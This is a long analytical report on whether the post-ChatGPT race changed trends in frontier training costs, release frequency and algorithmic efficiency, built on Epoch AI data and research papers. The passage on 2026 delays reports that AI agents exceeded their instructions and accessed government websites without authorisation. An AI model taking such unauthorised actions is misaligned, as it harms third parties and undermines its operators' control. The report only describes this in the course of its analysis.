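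Researchers have had few chances to check such estimates. For OPT-175B, Meta's training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the cloud method gives $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. In the first version of their study, Cottier and colleagues judged a single amortised estimate accurate to within a factor of three or four for GPUs and five for TPUs. Growth rates are more reliable because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the slope.

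### Growth before the race

The study looked at models released from October 2015 to December 2023 that were among the ten largest by compute when they came out. The growth rates in the revised version are:

| What the estimate counts | Growth a year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 2.4x | 2.0x–2.9x | 41 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 3.0x | 2.4x–3.7x | 22 |
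| Cloud rental | 2.5x | 2.1x–3.1x | 36 |
| Buying the hardware outright | 2.5x | 2.1x–3.0x | 40 |

The first version also estimated growth at 2.4x a year, based on 45 models, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. Varying the assumed depreciation rate within reasonable limits changed the costs by 10% to 15% but barely affected the growth rate.

The data end thirteen months after ChatGPT came out. Most of the models, including GPT-4, finished training before the race began, so the 2.4x annual growth in cost is largely a pre-race rate. It is a useful but loose baseline, because the trend accounts for only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost.

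### Why a later estimate is higher

Epoch AI's rate from November 2026 is 3.5x a year, well above 2.4x. After three years, a $40 million run would cost about $0.55 billion at the lower rate and $1.7 billion at the higher one. If both rates were right for their periods, the cost trend would have bent sharply upward.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Epoch AI gives the 3.5x rate without an interval, a list of models or a method. Its separate page on the cost of individual models still puts growth at 2.4x a year, even though the data there run to July 2025. Cost growth also has to fit with two other trends:

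cost growth = compute growth ÷ growth in computing power per dollar

The table applies this identity to two sets of figures. The earlier set combines Epoch AI's growth rate for all notable models from 2010 to May 2024 with the chip improvement that Cottier and colleagues assumed.

| Figures | Compute growth | Growth in computing power per dollar | Implied cost growth | Published cost growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
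| Earlier | 4.1x | 1.38x | 3.0x | 2.4x, or 3.0x without TPUs |
| 2026 | 5x | 1.49x | 3.4x | 3.5x |

The 2026 rates agree with one another. The earlier figures imply 3.0x, which matches the study's result for models trained without TPUs. Excluding TPU-trained models accounts for about 60% of the gap between 2.4x and 3.5x on a log scale, so that share of the gap is unrelated to the race.

Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of models. The 4.1x rate covers every notable model since 2010, while the 5x rate covers only the largest language models since 2020. Compute for the largest language models was already growing 5x a year in the data up to May 2024, so the higher rate doesn't reflect a recent acceleration. A change of method and sample therefore best explains the jump from 2.4x to 3.5x, although the jump could include a small upward bend. Even 3.5x lies inside the earlier interval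 for models trained without TPUs.

The identity also shows that chip prices could bend the cost line even if compute kept growing at the same rate. Up to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year, so growing compute 5x a year would have required spending to grow 4.7x a year. In 2025, performance per dollar rose 91%, so the same compute growth would have required spending to grow only 2.6x. An amortised estimate would smooth out much of this swing because it assumes that chips lose value at a constant rate, regardless of the market.

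### The most expensive runs, year by year

Epoch AI estimates the amortised cost of individual models in 2023 dollars. The three most expensive runs in each year were:

| Year of release | Most expensive | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI Five, $4 million | $0.3 million | $0.2 million |
| 2020 | GPT-3, $2 million | $0.3 million | $0.2 million |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG, $4 million | $0.8 million | $0.6 million |
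| 2022 | GPT-3.5, $5 million | $3 million | $0.7 million |
| 2023 | GPT-4, $40 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, $50 million | $30 million | $20 million |

In 2025 the only model on the list is Grok 4, at $500 million.

The record cost of a training run grew about as fast before GPT-4 as after it, at 2.9x a year from GPT-3 to GPt-4 and 3.0x a year afterwards. Growth appears to speed up sharply if the dividing line is instead GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The record hardly grew in the three years before GPT-3.5, then rose 100-fold in the 2.6 years to Grok 4, or 5.8x a year. Much of that rise is the step to GPT-4, whose training predates the race.

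That comparison is fragile too, because its result depends too much on whether one model is included. If it starts with OpenAI Five, a game-playing system, instead of GPT-3, growth before GPT-4 falls to about 2.0x a year and the line appears to bend. Leaving out OpenAI Five is still reasonable, as it was for the AlphaGo systems.

The later figures also have gaps. Costs seem to stay flat in 2024 and then jump tenfold, partly because the list has no figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024. Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips used, their rental price and the length of training imply a cloud cost of about $0.4 billion for that model. The amortised cost would be roughly half that, between the costs of Llama 3.1 and Grok 4.

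Grok 4's estimated training cost doesn't show whether costs are growing 2.4x or 3.5x a year. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, growth at those rates would give about $300 million or $730 million by July 2025. The Grok 4 estimate of $500 million is between the two, and its margin of error includes both.

### The final run is a small part of the bill

Like the compute figures, these costs cover only the final run. Epoch AI used press reports and its own estimates of training costs to break down OpenAI's compute spending in 2024:

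| Use of compute | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other research and development | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. But the final run's share is small regardless of these details. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive final run. Even with the top figure in each range, 100,000 H100s for 165 days at $3 an hour each, it would have cost $1.2 billion, under a quarter of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development.

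The final run used to be a larger part of the cost. Cottier and colleagues looked at GPT-3, OPT-175B, the open model BLOOM and Meta's overall computing. They concluded that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the final run was about 45% of total compute, compared with about 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024.

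This comparison exaggerates the fall, because the older figure covers the development of a single model and the newer one covers everything OpenAI's researchers did, including work on models it never released. The newer figure is also a share of spending, not of compute, which makes the final run look smaller. Still, these differences in definition probably don't explain all of a more than fourfold gap.

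One likely reason is that a company at the frontier has to find out for itself what works, and it can test many ideas on smaller models before committing hundreds of millions of dollars to one run. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies further behind could learn from the leaders, skip many of these experiments and spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, with a share about twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

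Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it spent another $8.95 billion. At least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of the total, down from 44% a year earlier. Anthropic doesn't disclose what its final runs cost, but if they are a small part of its bill, serving customers isn't the main reason.

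OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If costs grew 3.5x a year, a training run in March 2026 would cost $1.7 billion, only about 3% of that $50 billion.

### Comparing costs across 2022

The cost of the final training run used to be a fair guide to what developers were spending to advance, but it can now leave out most of the increase. At cloud prices, GPT-4's final run cost about $80 million, nearly half of its total development cost of about $180 million, excluding staff. GPT-4.5's final run, two years later, cost about $400 million, five times as much as GPT-4's. If we assume, purely for illustration, that a third of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024 went towards GPT-4.5, its development cost about $1.7 billion, nine times as much as GPT-4's.

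The available data can't show whether development spending bent upward after 2022. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but that series starts too late to show a bend. The only cost series that goes back far enough covers final training runs. Using final-run costs before 2022 and company budgets afterwards would produce a huge bend because the two measure different things.

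## How often frontier models are released

The race could affect release dates first, and developers do release models far more often than they did before ChatGPT. However, most of the extra releases are updates and smaller versions, and new generations arrive about once a year.

### New generations

The table shows the number of months between releases of models with a new whole number in their name. Most dates come from Epoch AI's list of models with a capabilities score. The dates for autumn 2026 come from OpenAI's own list of releases and from *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a post on the trade blog TecAdmin.

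| Company | Generations | Months between launches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 (February 2019), GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-5, GPT-6 (September 2026) | 15, 34, 29, 13 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 (December 2023), 2.0, 3, 4 (October 2026) | 12, 11, 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude (March 2023), 2, 3, 4, 5 (June 2026) | 4, 8, 15, 13 |

The race was under way for the whole time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, but that gap was nearly as long as the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-5 took almost two years to develop, according to Quartz. Google's generations have come at a steady pace, and Anthropic's are further apart than they were in its first year. If the race shortened the gaps between generations, the effect is visible only at OpenAI and clear only in 2026.

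Generation numbers are a rough guide, because companies choose them partly for marketing. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If we date GPT-3.5 by ChatGPT's launch, it came 30 months after GPT-3 but only 15 weeks before GPT-4.

The long wait between GPT-3 and GPT-4 also makes new frontier models seem rarer before the race than they were. DeepMind published a paper on Gopher (280 billion parameters) in December 2021, and Google published one on PaLM (540 billion) in April 2022. Both models were larger than GPT-3, but neither was released to the public. Counting them cuts the longest wait from 34 months to about 18. After ChatGPT, Google began to release its main models, which would have raised the number of releases even if it had trained no more models than before.

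### Versions, sizes and previews

OpenAI released nine models with new version numbers in the 467 days after GPT-5, from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026. They came seven and a half weeks apart on average, compared with about 16 weeks for its main releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3). The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3 was about as long as the whole 467-day period.

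Counting every version and size in Epoch AI's list gives these totals:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 10 | 17 | 11 |
| Google | 4 | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 25 | 37 | 25 |

The annual total more than tripled in two years and then levelled off, with 25 models by mid-August, a rate of about 40 a year. The list starts in 2023 and leaves out models with too few benchmark results, so it can't show how sharply releases increased when the race began.

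Much of the growth comes from changes in what companies release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 together with "mini" and "nano" versions, and GPT-5.6 as three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. It launched GPT-6 Astra alone, then added cheaper Sol and Luna versions 19 days later. According to *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI trained them with similar methods.

Companies also release previews. OpenAI offered o1-preview three months before the full o1, and Google gave cybersecurity defenders early access to Gemini 4 Carbon before its general release. Some releases are the same model with different restrictions. TecAdmin lists eight new models in the ten days from 9 to 18 November 2026, but two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only approved organisations can use it.

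A new version isn't always better. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scored about four points lower on the capabilities index than the March original, and Claude 2.1 scored about one point lower than Claude 2. Both differences are within the margin of error, but neither release moved the frontier forward.

### How long a model leads

Counting only models that set a new record leaves out most of these extra versions. In July 2026, Epoch AI used its capabilities index to measure how long each record-holder kept the top score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The 17 models that led from then until June 2026 did so for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

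The race seems to have shortened leads sharply, but the dates complicate this. GPT-4's year at the top came during the race, and short leads began only in 2024. Rivals needed time to catch up, and Claude 3 Opus came out when we would expect the first models trained on chips bought in response to ChatGPT. There is also no good baseline from before the race. The public index does not score models from before 2023, and Epoch AI's provisional estimates for them are very uncertain, though they suggest that none led for as long as GPT-4.

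Epoch AI's data from September 2026 show 17 new leading models after GPT-4. OpenAI replaced its own model in eight of those cases, so the lead passed between companies only nine times. OpenAI led for more than six months from September 2024, seven months from April 2025 and six months from December 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also gives 17 new leaders, but describes all of them as changes of hands.

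Some of the margins are tiny. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, although the 90% interval for its score is almost seven points wide. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is slightly behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the July data but slightly ahead in the September data, so the two lists of 17 leaders differ. Epoch AI treats any increase as a new record and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

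If a model has to beat the last record by at least three points to count, the September data contain only eight new records after GPT-4. GPT-4's lead grows to 15 months, and the median lead after it grows to 12 weeks. GPT-4 still led for much longer than its successors typically did, but the seven-week median is partly a result of counting very small improvements.

### Frequent records and fast progress

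Records can come more often without progress getting faster. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the index rose 35.5 points in 16 steps that averaged 2.2 points. If companies had released only four of those models, evenly spaced, each would have been about nine points better than the last, and records would have come every nine months instead of every ten weeks. The index would still have risen 11 points a year.

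The real series contains a similar contrast:

| Period | New records | Average gain | Average wait | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | 1 | 0.3 | 352 days | 0.3 |
| February to June 2024 | 3 | 1.2 | 37 days | 11 |
| June to December 2024 | 2 | 6.3 | 90 days | 26 |
| December 2024 to June 2026 | 11 | 1.8 | 49 days | 13 |

Records came most often in the spring of 2024. In the second half of that year they came less than half as often, but the index rose more than twice as fast because OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Counting records alone would have suggested a slowdown. The yearly rates are rough because each period is short and the scores are uncertain.

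Frequent releases can also make progress feel slower than it is. Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using benchmarks that mattered at the time, and found large improvements in both. GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the capabilities index. But OpenAI had released o3-pro two months earlier, so GPT-5 raised the record by only 2.5 points and was a small update for people who had used each model in between.

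### How many large models there are

Counting only new training runs is stricter, because it leaves out models that a developer made by training an existing one further. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. It also counts GPT-4o once, although three versions from 2024 have their own scores on the capabilities index.

The race has had much less effect on the yearly number of notable models with known training compute. Epoch AI reported in May 2025 that this number had fallen slightly since 2021. The fall may not be real, because models can take time to enter the database, but there was no surge like the one in releases.

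The number of models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute has grown faster. GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risks", and Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

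These counts can't show whether the race bent the trend upward. As frontier models use more compute, a growing number of ordinary models pass any fixed threshold, even if the growth rate stays constant. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP was near the record in 2023, but two years later Grok 4 used fifty times as much.

Epoch AI counted models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Typically, about three have been released each year since 2010. The number has grown 11% a year, though the trend is weak. It rose faster between 2019 and 2024, but the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT. More companies may now be training models with close to the record amount of compute, which would help explain why the lead changes so often.

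### Shorter gaps and the delays of 2026

Competition could also have shortened the gap between training and release. The gap was seven months for GPT-4 and six weeks for Grok 3, but the models come from different companies, so the difference can't establish a trend.

Knowledge cutoffs, the dates when training data end, are another clue to how quickly models are released. GPT-4's data mostly ended in September 2021, 18 months before its release. TecAdmin gives a cutoff of 18 May 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra, about six months before its release, and June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, about five months before its release. Part of this drop has causes other than faster releases. OpenAI didn't begin training GPT-4 until about eight months after its data ended, and developers can add newer data late in training. Still, a model released five months after its cutoff can't have gone through seven months of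 testing first.

In late 2026 two leading companies deliberately slowed down. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, after AI agents exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

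The delay barely interrupted OpenAI's releases. The company launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol the next day, GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers waited 75 days for a new Astra model, about three weeks longer than the average gap between new version numbers since GPT-5.

Anthropic's slowdown may matter more because it affects training as well as releases. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That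 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The six-week delay is almost as long as the median model leads the index, so it could keep Anthropic from leading it for a time. It would hardly change the trend line, since the index currently rises 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points in six weeks. Even the same delay at every company would only lower the line without changing its slope. The evaluation nonprofit METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

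The delays show that competition doesn't always push companies to release a model as soon as they can. If Anthropic's pause lasts, release dates will become a worse guide to what developers can build, as they were when Google kept PaLM to itself. A chart of released models would then flatten even if developers were still training better ones.

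## Algorithmic efficiency before and after 2022

The training compute of the largest models shows no clear bend, so better training methods are a likely way the race could have made capabilities improve faster. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer can reach the same performance with less training compute, through better algorithms or better data.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine compute and efficiency into one quantity:

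effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score, and a year later better methods reach it with a third of that, an efficiency multiplier of 3. If a developer also raises its training compute fivefold, to 5×10²⁵ FLOP, its new model will be as good as one trained with 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP using the old methods, so effective compute has grown 15x. If efficiency growth rose from 3x to 6x a year while training compute kept growing 5x, effective compute would grow 30x a year, but a chart of training compute would not show the acceleration.

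The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows about 5x a year and efficiency 2x to 6x, for a combined 10x to 30x a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a deliberately cautious combined rate of 10x. The uncertainty about efficiency is therefore as large as any bend in the trend we might find.

The uncertainty in estimates of algorithmic efficiency is so large because nobody observes efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to productivity, which economists calculate as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. Efficiency is likewise calculated as the improvement in models that compute doesn't explain, so any error in the compute figures or the test scores ends up in the estimate.

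*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early study, avoided some of this by retraining published models. It found that matching the best image classifier of 2012 took 44 times less compute by 2019, a gain of about 1.7x a year.

### The main estimate from before the race

For language models, the standard figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next word in three standard collections of text. The measure of prediction error is called loss, and lower is better. They started from a known scaling law:

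L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, and the other letters are constants. The paper adds progress over time by replacing N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the publication date, at rates n and d. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(n + d) years.

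The preferred fit gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This equals efficiency growth of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x).

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the rate of progress changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but only slightly faster after the other dates. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and warned that the test could easily miss a smaller one. They didn't test 2022, and their data cover at most the first year of the race, so the 2.7x rate mainly describes progress before the race.

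The estimate is also shaky. Anson Ho, who led the study, writes in Epoch AI's later review of the field, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that his method assumed every company had equally good methods at any date, which is clearly false and could bias the result in either direction. With updated data, the 95% interval widens to between 1.5x and 64x a year.

### The Chinchilla correction

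One of the largest known gains came just before the chatbot race. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models and less on additional training data. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM came close to this recipe, with fewer than two tokens of training text per parameter. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann showed that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Their recipe is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained with it.

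Ho and colleagues calculated that the new recipe can match the best loss possible under the old one with 1.75x less compute for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4x less for one the size of PaLM. At the usual rate of algorithmic progress, 2.7x a year, a 4x gain takes about 17 months, and developers could get this one without buying more chips.

DeepMind published Chinchilla eight months before ChatGPT's release, but the first large models to use its findings, probably including GPT-4, mostly appeared during the race. In a simple comparison of models from before and after November 2022, Chinchilla's gain would therefore be wrongly attributed to the race. If all other methods kept improving at 2.7x a year, adding a single 4x gain would raise average growth over the next three years to 4.3x a year. This would look like an upward bend in the trend, although it would be a level shift from research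 that predated the race.

The race may also have lowered measured efficiency. A small model trained on much more data than the Chinchilla optimum takes more compute to train to a given quality, but it is cheaper to run for millions of users. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), developers now overtrain frontier models by up to 100 times relative to that optimum, to save compute in deployment and reinforcement learning. This makes commercial sense, but it lowers efficiency as measured by training compute.

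### Higher estimates from the race years

Later studies give much higher rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

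Estimating k requires models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way, and only three families, all from Meta, had enough data. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that by k gives 1.77, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of model family. Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x, and the intervals for the three families run from 1x to 50x. The study describes the Llama 3.1 result as more suspect but reports no strong reason to drop it. Switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 would raise the estimated growth factor fivefold even if the actual rate of progress had not changed.

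The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* identifies, for each of a series of capability levels, the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. It then fits a line through those models to measure how quickly the minimum compute fell. In data from 2023 to 2025, the median slope is 16x a year, and an average using Scher's own weights is about 60x.

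Many of these lines rest on a handful of models, so an early model that used compute inefficiently can make the slope implausibly steep. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240-million-fold in a year. The simpler explanation is that xAI used a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods. Scher's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x, which is more cautious than his headline.

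### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between 3x and 60x comes from what each study measures. Frontier progress is how much the best models improve because of better methods. Catch-up progress is how quickly other developers can reproduce an existing level of performance with less compute. Catching up is usually easier because these developers know that the goal is possible, can often find out how the leader reached it, and can learn from the leader's model.

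In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and usually only the small model's training compute is counted. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation can therefore produce huge catch-up gains without advancing the frontier, because the larger model has to be trained first. *A Rosetta Stone* left out models known to be distilled, but Scher included them.

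In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold among the ten main developers, and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. These declines took at most 26 months, so the annual rates are at least 6x and 60x. Adding small developers to the sample therefore moves the estimate from the *Rosetta Stone* figure to MIRI's.

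At the frontier the same study found that efficiency mattered much less. Training compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models.

Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the test used. Ho's 2024 study measured loss on fixed collections of text and looked only at pre-training. Benchmarks also capture improvements in post-training, such as the roughly tenfold efficiency gain from reasoning models. But developers can choose training data that suits a popular benchmark, and scores then rise faster than the models' usefulness in other work.

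Better data may account for much of the measured progress. Patel and Han trained models with combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Efficiency grew only 1.57x a year when they measured both together. Their models were tiny, trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and careful selection of text probably helps small models most.

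Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds efficiency gains of about 3x a year, close to Ho's 2024 figure, but it measures the cost of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the decline in that cost.

### Gains that grow with compute

All these methods model efficiency as improving with time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the improvement may depend on compute instead.

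Researchers removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements increased efficiency by less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7x over an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, but the actual gain was 7.9x because the improvements overlapped. Gains of this size can't explain the 22,000-fold progress that Ho's 2024 study estimated for the decade.

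Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times less to reach a better one. An early transformer's advantage is 352x when extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Chinchilla, whose advantage also grows with scale, contributes another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total efficiency gain since 2012 to 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. On a log scale, the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of that gain.

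Efficiency can therefore keep rising even if nobody invents anything. Measured against an LSTM, a modern transformer design gains about 63% a year in efficiency when training compute grows 4.1x a year. This is what we would see if efficiency rose in proportion to compute to the power 0.35, because 4.1^0.35 is about 1.64. We can use that exponent to work out what a change in spending would do:

| Growth in training compute | Growth in efficiency, with no new inventions | Growth in effective compute |
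|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| 4.1x a year | 1.6x a year | 6.7x a year |
| 6x a year | 1.9x a year | 11x a year |

A race that only brought in money could thus make measured efficiency grow faster. But the training compute of the largest models grew at about the same rate before and after 2022, so this effect alone should have kept efficiency growing at a steady rate too. If money from the race funded that compute, it also funded the efficiency gains that came with it.

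The result also depends on the model used for comparison. When Gundlach and colleagues compare the same series of modern transformers with an ordinary transformer, the efficiency advantage stays at about 2x rather than growing.

The experiments are small, and the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the headline figures extrapolate the trend by about five orders of magnitude. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the study put the total at 6,930x, about twice the revised figure. The direction of causation is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and that they might have looked for other improvements if budgets had been flat. Epoch AI adds that capabilities have recently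 improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

### Can any estimate be split at 2022?

None of these studies reports separate rates for the years before and after ChatGPT. The table shows which years each one covers:

| Study | Years | Efficiency growth a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x |
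| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1x | – |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 1.49x–1.65x |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | October 2022–March 2025 | About 3.5x | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Slope from models of 2023–2024 | 6x | 1x–50x |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | 2x–200x |

The methods behind the table's estimates change along with the dates, so the sharp acceleration it seems to show may partly reflect the change in methods. The fairest available comparison is probably between Ho's 2024 study and Mertens and colleagues, since both estimate progress that all developers share. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain between the first and last parts of their data, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart, which gives the 3.5x in the table. That is somewhat faster than Ho's 2.7x but well inside Ho's interval, and it is based on a benchmark, whereas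 Ho's figure is based on loss.

An appendix to Ho's 2024 study gives a rough pre-race figure for catch-up, based on models that matched the loss of three older ones. The compute needed halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2's level, every 6.9 months for Gopher's and every 14.9 months for that of Nvidia's Megatron-LM. That is 1.7x to 4x a year, far below MIRI's 16x to 60x. Scher's method raises the MIRI figure, though, because he kept only the model that used the least compute at each stage and measured performance with benchmarks rather than loss. Distillation and better post-training also raise it, but those are real advances, so some of the difference may be a true speedup in catch-up, though the data can't show how much.

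Patel and Han's experiment could in principle be split at 2022, because it has a recipe and a collection of text for every year. But the split would leave only three or four points on each side, and some of the early ones gave odd results. The Pile, a pre-race collection, did worse than the 2019 text on their test because it contains so much legal, medical and computer text. A weak result just before 2022 makes later progress look faster.

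Ho's best guess is that efficiency, including post-training, now grows about 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. He thinks progress may have sped up in recent years but isn't sure how fast it was before. Hiring could explain a speedup, as the number of people working at AI laboratories has grown about 140% a year since ChatGPT's release, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. But more researchers may not mean faster progress if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

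### What the leading companies stopped publishing

The data also become less reliable at about the time the race begins. An efficiency estimate requires a model's release date, performance and training compute. The papers on GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM gave the number of parameters and tokens, so anyone could calculate the compute. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave neither and cited competition as one reason. Google and Anthropic don't publish these figures for their main models either.

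Studies of the period after 2022 therefore rely heavily on developers that still publish, such as Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Comparing their results with earlier ones partly means comparing followers after 2022 with the leaders before it. If the current leaders' unpublished methods are better than the published ones, the data understate progress at the frontier since 2022.

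Missing models can also exaggerate catch-up progress. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but the data exclude it because there is no reliable figure for its compute. Grok 3 therefore becomes the starting point, which makes every later model that used less compute look like a dramatic improvement.

Outside estimates don't fully solve this. Epoch AI derives some of them from benchmark scores by assuming how efficient a developer's methods are, so using those estimates to measure efficiency would largely reproduce that assumption.

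Secrecy can also move a breakpoint. If a company discovers a method in 2022 and keeps it private until others find it in 2024, the gain will appear in public data two years late. Secrecy may also slow the field's progress, because each company has to make the same discovery itself. Mertens and colleagues find that differences between companies explain 14–18% of the variation in performance across their main samples, more than shared progress explains. Their data begin in October 2022, so they can't show whether companies had fewer secrets before the race.

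## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its 2024 bend

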